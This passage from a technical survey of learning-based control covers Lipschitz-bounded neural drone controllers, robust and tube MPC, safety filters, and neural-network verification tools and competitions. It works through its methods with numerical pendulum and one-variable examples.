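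The aerodynamic force depends on the motor commands, so the network needs as inputs the same commands that the controller is about to compute. Shi and colleagues use the previous commands instead. The resulting error is at most the network's Lipschitz constant L times the change in the commands. They assume that this change is at most ρ|s|, where s is the velocity error plus Λ times the position error. If the feedback gain is K and the network's force error is at most ε, then s obeys an equation like the one above, and the drone's position ends up within

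ε / (Λ(K − Lρ))

of its target. The stability condition is K > Lρ. In SI units, K = 5, Λ = 2, Lρ = 1 and a force error of 0.5 would give a bound of about 6 centimetres.

To limit L, Shi and colleagues use spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix during training so that the product of the matrices' norms stays at a chosen value. In flight, the baseline controller, which lacked the learned correction, ended its landings about 13 cm too high, while the new one reached the ground. On a path that passed low over the edge of a table, the learned correction reduced the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 cm. Without spectral normalisation, the network could produce unexpected commands that led to a crash.

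A small Lipschitz constant does not make a network accurate. A network that always outputs zero has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but its error is the entire aerodynamic force. Shi and colleagues assume that the error has a bound ε, and support this by noting that networks tend to generalise well to new data from almost the same distribution.

Wind changes the aerodynamic forces during flight, so a fixed correction is not enough. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, write the force as φ(x)a. The network φ is the same in every wind, while the controller adapts the short list of coefficients a in flight. They prove that the position error shrinks to at most

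C₁|force that φ cannot represent| + C₂|measurement noise| + C₃(λ|a| + |a'|),

with each term at its largest value over time. The λ comes from a part of the update rule that pulls the coefficients towards zero. It makes the proof independent of persistent excitation, whose absence let the gains drift in the experiments of Rohrs and colleagues. In return, some error can remain even in a steady wind.

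O'Connell and colleagues trained φ on 12 minutes of flight in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second and tested it in winds of up to 12.1. At the highest wind speed, the mean tracking error was 8.7 cm, compared with 11.2 cm for the same adaptation rule without a learned φ. The theorem allows for such winds, but it does not give the size of the force that φ cannot represent in them.

*Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on the network's accuracy by adding a classical observer, which compares the drone's measured motion with the model and estimates any disturbance the network missed. The proof assumes a limit on how fast the true disturbance changes, but needs no bound on the size of the network's error. The controller limits how fast its own commands change. The remaining requirement is a small-gain condition, which is easier to meet when the network's Lipschitz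 constant is small.

Their tests show the trade-off. The table gives the mean height error in centimetres at the end of a landing. They had trained the network only on flat ground.

| Lipschitz limit | Flat ground | Near a slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.53 |
| 2.0 | 1.43 | 2.59 |
| Observer without a network | 1.84 | 0.66 |

A limit of 1.0 worked best on flat ground, but near the slope even the best network did not really improve on the observer alone. The standard deviation was often about as large as the mean, so the ranking is only approximate.

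Fast flight close to the ground was harder still. A simple feedback controller had an error of 4.08 cm, and adding a network trained on slow landings raised it to 5.47 cm. The error was 1.91 cm with the observer alone and 4.09 cm with the network and observer together. Retraining the network on 30 seconds of this kind of flight reduced the combination's error to 0.89 cm.

Other recent designs restrict the correction differently. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) penalises the norms of the weight matrices in the training loss, which discourages a large Lipschitz constant but sets no limit in advance. *Stable Fiber-Koopman Residual Dynamics for Environment-Constrained Robust Control* (2026) requires the correction to contract and analyses the input-to-state stability of the combined model.

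### Planning with a margin

The drone controllers follow a given path. Model predictive control (MPC) also plans the path and can account for limits on states and inputs. A plan that barely satisfies a limit in the model may violate it on the plant, so robust MPC tightens each limit by the largest possible prediction error.

The earlier pendulum with an uncertain motor shows how much room this takes. Its torque can reach 0.25, and the mismatch is an acceleration of up to ε = 0.5. Suppose the angle has to stay within 30 degrees. If the controller simply carries out its planned torques, the error of the linear model can grow to

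(ε/2)(cosh(√2 t) − 1),

which reaches 30 degrees after 1.3 seconds. No longer plan can satisfy the tightened limit. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) acknowledges that margins of this type can grow with the length of the plan and, in extreme cases, leave no feasible plan.

The usual remedy is to plan for feedback as well. The controller applies

T = T_plan − 0.75(θ − θ_plan) − 0.5(ω − ω_plan),

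and the deviation from the plan then never exceeds ε/4, or 7.2 degrees. The plan has to keep the angle within 22.8 degrees. It also has to leave torque for the feedback, which can need up to 0.095, so the plan itself may use only 0.155 of the available 0.25. The band around the plan is called a tube, and the method tube MPC.

A complete proof must also rule out plans that lead to a state from which no permitted plan exists. Designers therefore usually require each plan to end in a small forward invariant set, where a simple controller can take over. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* states a typical result: if the first planning problem has a solution, so does every later one, and the closed loop is input-to-state stable. The permitted mismatch shrinks geometrically as the number of planning steps grows. If errors can grow by 20% per step, going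 from 10 to 20 steps cuts the permitted mismatch to about a sixth.

In that work, ε measures how far a neural network deviates from the MPC controller it imitates. Both are known functions, so an engineer can check the bound on ε by computation. If ε instead measures the mismatch between a learned model and the plant, the engineer can't check the bound by computation alone, because the plant's exact dynamics are unknown.

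Margins can also be probabilistic. Schoellig and colleagues give an example in which a simulated car has to cross bumpy terrain at a speed of at most 0.6. The learned model supplies a standard deviation σ for each predicted speed v, and the controller requires

|v| + βσ ≤ 0.6.

If σ is 0.1, β = 2 lowers the limit on the predicted speed to 0.4. In the paper's simulation, the car broke the speed limit with β = 0. With β = 2, it broke the limit less, but the cost was higher. Adding training data from a part of the terrain the recordings had missed lowered the cost, and the car no longer broke the limit.

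This is weaker than the worst-case margin for the pendulum. If the prediction errors are normally distributed, β = 2 leaves a 2.3% chance of speeding at any step where the planned speed equals the tightened limit. Over 20 such steps, the chance of speeding at least once could be as high as 46%.

### Filters that change unsafe inputs

Robust MPC builds safety into the main controller. A safety filter instead checks the input that another controller proposes and changes it only as much as necessary to keep the state in a forward invariant set. The other controller can then be a neural network with no proven properties.

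The simplest filter to run uses a barrier function b, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter chooses the input closest to the proposed one from those that satisfy b' ≥ −αb. For the pendulum, let α = 1 and b = 0.28 − V, where V is the Lyapunov function from the first section, so that the angle stays within 30 degrees wherever b is positive. At θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.4, the condition is T ≤ −0.05. The filter leaves a proposed torque of −0.1 unchanged but replaces a proposed torque of zero with −0.05. If the model's acceleration may be wrong by up to 0.2, the condition becomes T ≤ −0.075.

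The barrier function covers only some of the states from which the rod can be kept safe. A motor that can supply a torque of 0.3 can stop a rod passing upright at 1.4 radians per second before it reaches 30 degrees, but this filter accepts at most 0.75 radians per second.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the true limit by working backwards from the states that violate the constraints to every state from which a violation is unavoidable. To allow for mismatch, the calculation assumes the worst possible disturbance at each moment. In the pendulum example, a mismatch of 0.2 lowers the maximum safe speed in the upright position from 1.4 to 1.3. But the method needs a grid over all states, which is as impractical for a drone's 12 state variables as the sampling grid described earlier.

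At each step, a predictive filter looks for a backup plan that starts with the proposed input, obeys all the constraints and ends in a small set known to be safe. If none exists, the filter makes the smallest change to the input that allows one. This avoids computing a large safe set in advance.

Based on the comparison by Schoellig and colleagues, the differences are as follows.

| Filter | Work in advance | Work at each step | Caution |
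|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Very heavy beyond a few state variables | Light | Lowest, close to the largest possible safe set |
| Barrier function | Finding a valid function, often difficult for nonlinear plants | Light, one constraint | Usually higher, since the set is smaller |
| Predictive | Finding a small safe set for the end of the plan | Heavy, a whole trajectory | Lower with longer plans |

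All three can fail if the mismatch is larger than the designer allowed for. The plant may then reach a state for which the filter has no permitted input. To handle this, many designs soften the constraints, letting the optimiser violate them for a large penalty. The filter still produces an input, but it no longer guarantees safety.

### Optimisers and optimistic errors

Model predictive control (MPC) searches for inputs that perform well on the model, so it tends to select plans whose performance the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would all work equally well on the plant, and the model's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The planner picks the plan with the best prediction, which on average overestimates that plan's performance by 3.2 standard deviations of the error.

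An optimiser that follows the model's gradients can move directly towards such errors. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) describes an earlier result by Boney and colleagues in which further optimisation made the plan worse in reality, while its predicted performance stayed high. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that even a model with a low prediction error can rank two control policies in the wrong order.

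*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot arm has to move a cube. The learned model wrongly predicted that some grasps that missed the cube would attach it to the arm, and a planner trained on the model used those grasps. A better search could not have fixed this, because the search was working as intended. Retraining the model on the failed attempts, and then the planner on the new model, raised the success rate on the harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6%, and from 66.6% to 84.8% for a second model.

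The effect is not always large. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual performance in a two-link pendulum swing-up task, and suggests that short plans and constant replanning help. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that all its planners were too optimistic, but by similar amounts. It found no evidence that a planner combining gradients and sampling exploited the model more than one that uses sampling alone.

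This selection effect does not weaken a mismatch bound that holds at every state and input, because the bound covers whichever plan the optimiser picks. A low average error on test data does not guarantee a low error on that plan. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports a similar problem with learned reward functions, which score how good an outcome is. In most of its tasks, searching harder made the true result worse, and the usual checks on held-out data missed this because they did not cover the plans that the optimiser would choose.

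### Where the bound comes from

The method for obtaining a bound depends on the type of model. For linear plants, Schoellig and colleagues use the statistical error bounds described earlier to guarantee robust stability and constraint satisfaction. The constraints hold either for every plant within the bounds or with a chosen probability.

For neural networks, they list error bounds that rely on regularity assumptions such as a Lipschitz constant. They also list guarantees of stability, including input-to-state stability, but not of constraint satisfaction. These are only typical examples, and a network with a known error bound can still be used in robust MPC.

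A Gaussian process interpolates between data points and gives each prediction a standard deviation, which usually grows with distance from the data. Schoellig and colleagues link it to probabilistic constraint satisfaction, and to worst-case safety if the true dynamics lie within its confidence region. But the standard deviation depends on assumptions about how smooth the function is. In their terrain example, a model with the wrong settings made wrong predictions with small standard deviations where it had no data. A Gaussian process also predicts only one step at a time, and most methods approximate how its uncertainty grows over a longer plan.

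The main objection to all these proofs is that ε is usually assumed or estimated from test data. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) notes that robust adaptive MPC typically assumes that an initial set of parameters contains the true plant. Jimenez Rodriguez (2026), in *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control*, certifies a forward invariant set for a segway, but the certificate applies only if each parameter varies by no more than 2%.

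Test data are a poor substitute for a proven error bound. They cannot bound the error between samples, and the statistical guarantee they give is weak. If the error stays below ε in 1,000 independent tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it exceeds ε in at most 0.3% of cases. For a controller that runs 50 times a second, the error could still exceed ε about once every seven seconds. The figure also assumes that the controller visits the same kinds of states as the tests, but the optimiser may lead it to different ones.

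Another option is to bound the model's error only with a stated probability. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) measures how far a learned building model drifts from recorded data after one step, two steps and so on, and sets a separate margin for each. This avoids the very cautious margins that Lipschitz constants can produce. A simple version runs the model on 99 recorded trajectories, finds the largest error in each, and uses the 95th smallest of these errors as the margin. The model's error on a new trajectory from the same distribution stays within that margin with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee may not hold for a new controller, because it can produce trajectories from a different distribution.

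Engineers can also monitor the mismatch during operation. Schoellig and colleagues describe event-triggered learning, in which the controller updates its model when a test indicates that the model is no longer accurate enough. Zhang and colleagues use an observer that responds continuously. Monitoring detects an error only after it has begun to affect the plant, so the controller still needs a margin for the delay. An unexpected acceleration of 2 radians per second squared lasting a tenth of a second changes the pendulum's velocity by 0.2 radians per second, more than a quarter of the speed that the barrier filter allows at upright.

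Dennstädt (2026), in *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance*, avoids the need for a known ε. The controller combines MPC on a learned model with feedback that becomes stronger as the tracking error approaches a preset limit. A simple example of such feedback is

x' = d + u, u = −x/(1 − x²).

For any bounded d, a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there. With a constant d = 10 it settles at 0.95, and with d = 100 at 0.995. The method still needs a strong enough actuator and structural assumptions, such as stable internal dynamics and a known direction in which the input acts on the output. In the example, u has to be as large as d, so the required actuator strength can't be known in advance without a bound on d.

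The remaining option is to choose a large ε, which reduces the control input available for the plan. For the pendulum with tube MPC, doubling ε from 0.5 to 1 raises the angle margin to 14 degrees and leaves the plan a torque of only 0.06 out of the motor's 0.25. At ε = 1.3, the feedback needs all the torque, leaving none for the plan.

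## Computed certificates for individual trained networks

The proofs in the previous section describe a network by one or two constants, such as its Lipschitz constant or an error bound. Verification software uses the network's actual weights. It takes a trained network, a set of starting states and a claim about every trajectory from those states, and tries to prove the claim or find a counterexample. If its bounds are too loose or it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

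### Bounding a single step

Consider a system with one state variable that moves in discrete steps,

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with u = −relu(x) + relu(−x),

where x⁺ is the next state and relu(z) = max(0, z). The controller is a network with two neurons. For positive x, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs zero. For negative x, the first outputs zero and the second outputs −x. In both cases u = −x, so x⁺ = 0.2x, and states between −1 and 1 move to between −0.2 and 0.2.

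A network with hundreds of neurons rarely simplifies like this, so software needs a mechanical method. The simplest is interval arithmetic, which replaces every quantity by its range. If x lies in [−1, 1], then 1.2x lies in [−1.2, 1.2] and each neuron's output lies in [0, 1]. That puts u in [−1, 1] and x⁺ in [−2.2, 2.2]. This range contains every possible next state but is 11 times too wide, because the calculation allows x = 1 and u = 1 at the same time. The error compounds, and after ten steps the computed range is about ±2,700, while the true range is about ±0.0000001.

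An oversized set can still prove safety, because if it contains no unsafe states, no real trajectory of the model reaches one. If it does contain some, the model could be either safe or unsafe.

Splitting the starting interval at zero makes each neuron linear on each half. On [0, 1], the first outputs x and the second outputs zero. Interval arithmetic on the two halves still gives [−1, 1.2] and [−1.2, 1], because it drops the relation u = −x. If the software keeps that relation, both halves give x⁺ = 0.2x, and together they give the exact range.

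### Keeping the relations between variables

Zonotopes keep such relations by writing each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example, let x = e₁. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) always lies in the strip between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, so it equals 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂, where the new unknown e₂ stands for the position within the strip. The second neuron outputs 0.25 − 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃ in the same way. Adding everything up gives

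x⁺ = 0.2e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃,

which lies between −0.7 and 0.7. The terms in e₁ cancel as they should, and the remaining excess comes from the two strips. In several dimensions, the points of this form make up a symmetric polytope, the zonotope. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the unknowns and can therefore follow curved sets.

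Linear bound propagation looks for one linear function above the output and another below it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier does this. If a neuron's input z ranges from a negative value l to a positive value h, then

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts at the output and works back to the input, replacing each neuron by whichever of the two lines keeps the bound valid. For the upper bound in the example, this gives

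x⁺ ≤ 1.2x − αx + 0.5(1 − x) = (0.7 − α)x + 0.5.

The right-hand side can reach 1.2 when α = 0, but it is always 0.5 when α = 0.7. The verifier uses gradient methods to find the α that gives the tightest bound. Each backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

| Method | Computed range of x⁺ |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | ±2.2 |
| Interval arithmetic, split at zero | ±1.2 |
| Zonotope | ±0.7 |
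| Linear bounds with the best α | ±0.5 |
| Linear bounds, split at zero | ±0.2 (exact) |

Branch-and-bound automates the splitting. If the bounds on a box of states are too loose to settle the claim, the software cuts the box in two and bounds each half separately. It can cut the longest side, or the side along which the linear bound varies most. It can instead split a neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to that neuron as two cases. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. But halving every side of a 12-dimensional box just once produces 4,096 smaller ones, and the worst-case hardness results described earlier still apply.

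### Enclosing motion in continuous time

Between two control updates, a physical plant follows a differential equation, so the software has to enclose the exact solution, not just a solver's approximation. Many tools do this with Taylor models. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes a Taylor model as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

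Take x' = −x, with starting states x₀ between −1 and 1 and a time step of 0.1. Guess that

x(t) = x₀(1 − t) + r, with r between −0.01 and 0.01.

To test the guess, the software substitutes it into the integral form of the equation, x(t) = x₀ − ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds. This gives the same polynomial plus a new error, of which at most 0.005 comes from the missing x₀t²/2 term and at most 0.001 from r. The total, 0.006, is smaller than the guessed 0.01, so the true solution lies within the enclosure by a fixed-point argument. At t = 0.1 the enclosure is ±0.906, and the true range is ±0.905.

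A tool for closed loops alternates between the two kinds of calculation. It bounds the controller's output over the current set of states, computes a set that contains the plant's motion until the next control update, and repeats from the new set of states. Each round slightly overestimates the set of possible states, and the next round may magnify that error.

### Checking a Lyapunov condition

A reachable set covers a limited time. To cover all future times, the software can check a Lyapunov function V, which may itself be a network. For a closed loop x⁺ = g(x), Li and colleagues verify that every state x in a box B satisfies

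[V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B] or V(x) ≥ ρ,

for chosen constants κ and ρ. If so, the part of the box where V < ρ is forward invariant, and every trajectory that starts there converges to the equilibrium. The last alternative is necessary because the verifier works on boxes, while the region V < ρ usually has a curved edge. States outside that region do not have to satisfy anything.

In the example, let V = x². For x between 0.5 and 1, the next state is between 0.1 and 0.2, so V(g(x)) is at most 0.04 while V(x) is at least 0.25. The same calculation works for x between 0.25 and 0.5, then between 0.125 and 0.25, and so on, but no finite number of these intervals reaches zero. Verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Seven intervals on each side cover every state with absolute value from 0.01 to 1, which proves that all trajectories come within 0.01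 of zero. Proving convergence to zero requires another argument, such as analysing the linear approximation.

A tolerance in the verifier has a similar effect. In one of Li and colleagues' code samples, κ is 0.1 and the verifier lets V(g(x)) exceed its limit by up to one millionth. This guarantees only that V falls to about 0.00001 over many steps.

In continuous time, the condition involves the gradient of V. The verifier adds the gradient calculation to the network as extra operations and bounds them like any others. It must also show that trajectories cannot leave through the sides of the box.

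### Four tools on twelve closed loops

An annual "friendly competition" compares such tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers this year's competition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. Several benchmarks have more than one version. In each benchmark, a neural network controls a plant with known equations. The plants have at most 12 state variables, the networks have at most a thousand neurons, and the time horizons run from 0.4 to 40 seconds.

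CORA proved 14 claims, disproved seven and left two undecided. One of the 14 proofs covers a smaller set of starting states than the benchmark specifies. CROWN-Reach, which combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, also proved 14 and disproved seven, and left one undecided. JuliaReach, which uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, proved 11, disproved four and left three undecided. The fourth tool, immrax, reported only six results.

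The table gives times in seconds for some of the proofs. A dash means that the tool reported no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown | – |
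| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 6 s | 411.6 | 134.9 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | – | unknown | – |

No tool was best on every problem. CORA was by far the fastest to prove that the quadrotor climbs to a height of about 1 and stays there. CROWN-Reach had to divide the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 boxes, and JuliaReach succeeded only when each starting range was a hundredth of its required width. However, CORA was the one that failed on the double pendulum.

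Even CORA's quadrotor proof covers a range of starting values for only some of the state variables. Position and velocity can each start anywhere within ±0.4, but all three angles and all three rotation rates must start at exactly zero, so the proof does not cover a quadrotor that starts with a slight tilt.

Nobody has solved the spacecraft docking problem, although it has only four state variables and a linear plant. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. CORA's simulated trajectories looked stable, but its computed set grew without bound over the 40 seconds, much as the interval arithmetic bounds did in the one-variable example. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The thin safety margin probably contributes too, because at the closest starting position the limit is 0.403 and the fastest permitted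 starting speed is 0.396, so a proof can tolerate hardly any overestimate of the speed. With the starting velocities halved, JuliaReach proved the claim in about seven seconds.

A cart that balances a pole was difficult to verify for another reason. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds of motion has to pass through the network 500 times. CORA completed the proof only with each starting range reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the volume of the original starting set.

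Some of the claims were false. Three tools found starting states from which a simple airplane model exceeds its limits, in one case within 0.7 seconds. CORA and JuliaReach then confirmed the violation with a rigorous enclosure, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors.

In two other results, the verdict depended on how the loop was described. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the tools simplified the pilot's behaviour. With an initial climb rate of −22.5, the system is safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but unsafe if the pilot always chooses the worst. On the single pendulum, the other three tools proved the claim for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. The version of immrax in the competition can only handle a controller that acts continuously, and for that loop the claim is false.

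The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the set of proved, disproved and open claims hardly changed. JuliaReach became faster, mainly because its developers rewrote the underlying libraries. Its double-pendulum proof took 14 minutes, down from 40.

### Branch-and-bound over the whole loop

Computed sets grow partly because tools discard information about how the states at different times relate to each other. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this with CLIPPER, which treats all the time steps as one large network. It replaces the plant's nonlinear terms with linear bounds, like those used for neurons, and passes the bounds through the plant and controller together. It can split the state at an intermediate time as well as at the start.

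Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 competition, with the plants' differential equations replaced by Euler steps. CLIPPER solved ten, proving six of the eight claims that hold and computing reachable sets for the four that do not. By the same count, CORA solved eight and immrax seven. CLIPPER was much faster than earlier methods that also treat the plant and network as one problem. On a model of a car, it took 79 seconds, while two of those methods took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. CORA took 13 seconds. CLIPPER describes each set as a box, which fits poorly when the set rotates as the car turns.

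Splitting intermediate states made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in two tests and took 15% to 25% more computing time. But CLIPPER failed on the quadrotor and on spacecraft docking, as did every other tool in that comparison. CORA failed on this version of the quadrotor but succeeded in the 2026 competition. The two results are consistent because the Euler steps in this version change the closed loop.

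### Training for easier proofs

The two navigation controllers in the competition are the same size and have the same task, steering a robot around an obstacle to a goal. Sasaki and colleagues trained the standard controller on individual states. For the robust one, they replaced each state with a small set of states and used the whole set to update the weights. Both controllers satisfy the claim, but CORA needed 411.6 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 640 boxes for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. It ran six times faster on the robust controller, while CORA sped up by a factor of about 180, so one benchmark is not enough to say how large the benefit usually is.

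How hard a property is to prove depends on the network's weights as well as on the function they compute. In the one-variable example, a network that outputs −x without any relu neurons computes the same function as the original. Interval arithmetic would still fail on it, but linear bounds would be exact without splitting. A benchmark called Relusplitter makes properties harder to prove by rewriting networks so that they compute the same outputs but have more neurons whose input can take either sign.

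An engineer can also use the verifier during training. If it finds a state where the Lyapunov condition fails, the engineer adds that state to the training data, retrains the controller and the Lyapunov function together, and checks again. The training loss can also include the computed bounds, because linear bounds are differentiable.

### When the plant model is itself a network

In ARCH-COMP, the verifier takes the equations of every plant as given. A separate competition, VNN-COMP, includes a stability problem in which the plant model is also a network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track, most of them unrelated to control.

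The stability benchmark combines a controller, a Lyapunov function V and a small network trained to imitate the motion of a quadrotor in a vertical plane. The problem has six state variables. Each of the 80 instances tests whether the Lyapunov condition holds throughout a random ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂ around the equilibrium. The time limit averaged less than half a minute per instance.

Only two tools solved all 80 instances: alpha-beta-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, and Vibecheck, which was written over two months with an AI coding assistant. Each proved 68 instances and found counterexamples in the other 12. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, found eight, but neither proved any instances.

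The 12 counterexamples mean that this Lyapunov function does not work in every ring, so the benchmark tests verifiers but is not a complete stability proof for one region. The results also cover only a small network whose neurons are all relus. The proposers chose this network to avoid the sines and cosines in the quadrotor's equations, which many verifiers cannot handle.

Another benchmark tests safety for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem combines the plant, the controller and a safety function in a single network. The verifier checks whether every state the function marks as safe satisfies the constraints and leads only to other safe states. Six of the 12 functions passed and six failed, and three tools gave the right answer for all 12.

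These results are only as reliable as the software that produces them. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. An early prototype made 955 such errors, largely because of a bug, and the otherwise strong NeuralSAT made 94. Alpha-beta-CROWN made one and Vibecheck made none.

The count may miss some false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and penalise a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

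### Reachable sets of neural ODEs

Neither competition asks for the reachable set of a neural ODE, where the network supplies the velocity at every moment. The software has to combine a bound on the network with an enclosure of the motion, and a loose bound on the network can change the result completely. Take the model

x' = −relu(x) + relu(−x),

which is x' = −x in disguise, and let the current set be [−r, r]. Interval arithmetic only shows that the speed is at most r in either direction, so the computed set grows like eᵗ. The zonotope strips give x' = −x plus an error of at most r/2, so the set shrinks like e^(−t/2). Starting from r = 1, the two methods give ±148 and ±0.08 after five units of time, and the true range is ±0.007.

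NNV can use star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow linear constraints on the shared unknowns, to analyse neural ODEs. GoTube is faster on modern hardware, but Shen and Chou point out that its guarantees are statistical.

Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, handles neural ODEs with linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the motion. General Taylor models become very large in high dimensions. With 72 state variables plus time, a full cubic polynomial has 70,300 coefficients for each state variable. DiffReach keeps only the linear terms, which need 74 coefficients, or adds a limited set of quadratic ones. The interval part of the Taylor model accounts for the omitted terms. The fixed size suits graphics processors, and Shen and Chou report experiments with up to 72 dimensions.

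The computed set is also differentiable with respect to the weights and the planned inputs. Shen and Chou use this during training to penalise large reachable sets, starting with short horizons and small uncertainties and then increasing both. During operation, their predictive controller computes a reachable set for each candidate plan and adjusts the best candidates to shrink their sets. They demonstrate the method on a quadrotor and on pushing a T-shaped object, including with a real robot.

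In the pushing task, the sets describe what the learned model can do from a box of possible starting states. Shen and Chou's planning problem uses that box to account for modelling errors, sensing errors and disturbances. This may be reasonable for a controller that measures the state and replans after a short time. Over a longer plan, however, an error in the vector field keeps adding to the deviation, and a box around the starting state cannot be assumed to bound that deviation unless someone has shown that the box is large enough.

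### Disturbances, rounding and limited regions

Verifiers can include model mismatch if someone supplies a bound on it. Li and colleagues extend the Lyapunov condition to a system x⁺ = f(x, w) with an unknown disturbance w:

V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ measures the size of the disturbance. If ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, a state that starts with V at most ρ stays there. In the one-variable example, let x⁺ = 0.2x + w and V = |x|, with κ = 0.8. The state then stays between −1 and 1 as long as w is at most 0.8 in size. If w can reach 0.9, the state can leave.

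Sensing errors can be written in the same form. The competition benchmarks give the controller the exact state x, but a real sensor might report x + e, where e is the error. The controller then outputs −(x + e), and the next state is 0.2x − e. If e can be as large as 0.1 in either direction, the range after one step widens from ±0.2 to ±0.3. For a plant with 12 state variables, sensing errors can add 12 unknowns at every control update, which makes the proof much harder.

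For the quadrotor network in VNN-COMP, an engineer could bound the mismatch between the network and the quadrotor's equations, because both are known functions and alpha-beta-CROWN can bound sines and cosines. That would extend the proof to the equations, but not to a physical quadrotor with worn motors. If the network is trained on measurements, there are no equations to compare it with, and the bound on w needs the kind of smoothness assumption discussed earlier. Without that assumption, the proof has the same weakness as the stability proofs for Abduweili and Liu's 40 models, none of which carried over to the plant.

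Whether a guarantee accounts for solver error depends on the method. Taylor models and CORA's continuous-time sets cover the exact solution, including the motion between time steps. A proof about Euler steps covers only the step times. A robot moving at 2 metres per second with 0.1-second steps travels 20 centimetres between them, so it could pass through a thin wall without any computed state being inside the wall.

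Rounding is a smaller problem, but it matters when a claim holds by a small margin. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT can account for rounding errors when it runs on a CPU. VNN-COMP gives full points to a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but does not let it overturn another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to a borderline question and both earn full points.

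A proof covers only the starting states and times in its specification. The pendulum benchmark, for example, limits the angle only between 0.5 and 1 second after the start. A Lyapunov proof removes the time limit, but only for states inside the verified region. If a gust pushes the plant outside that region, the proof no longer applies, even if the model is perfect.

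## What can be read from a trained model

A certificate proves one stated claim about a model. To find errors that nobody thought to check for, an engineer has to understand what the model's parameters mean, how the model behaves overall, and why it leads to a particular decision.

### Parameters and hidden variables

The weights of a neural network have no units or physical names, and their values are not unique. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. So does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh neuron, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A layer of ten tanh neurons therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, weight settings that compute the same function. Networks that compute different functions can also fit the same data, as long as they agree at the recorded states.

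State variables can be just as arbitrary if no sensor measures them. Suppose an engineer records only the pendulum's angle and torque, and lets the model learn a second variable a. Near upright, a could turn out to be the angular velocity, but training could equally well find

θ' = a − θ, a' = θ + a + 8T.

Here a is the sum of the angle and the angular velocity. Eliminating a gives θ'' = 2θ + 8T, the usual linear model, so both versions fit any recording of angles and torques equally well. An engineer who mistook a for the angular velocity would think that a rod held still at 0.1 radians was moving at 0.1 radians per second.

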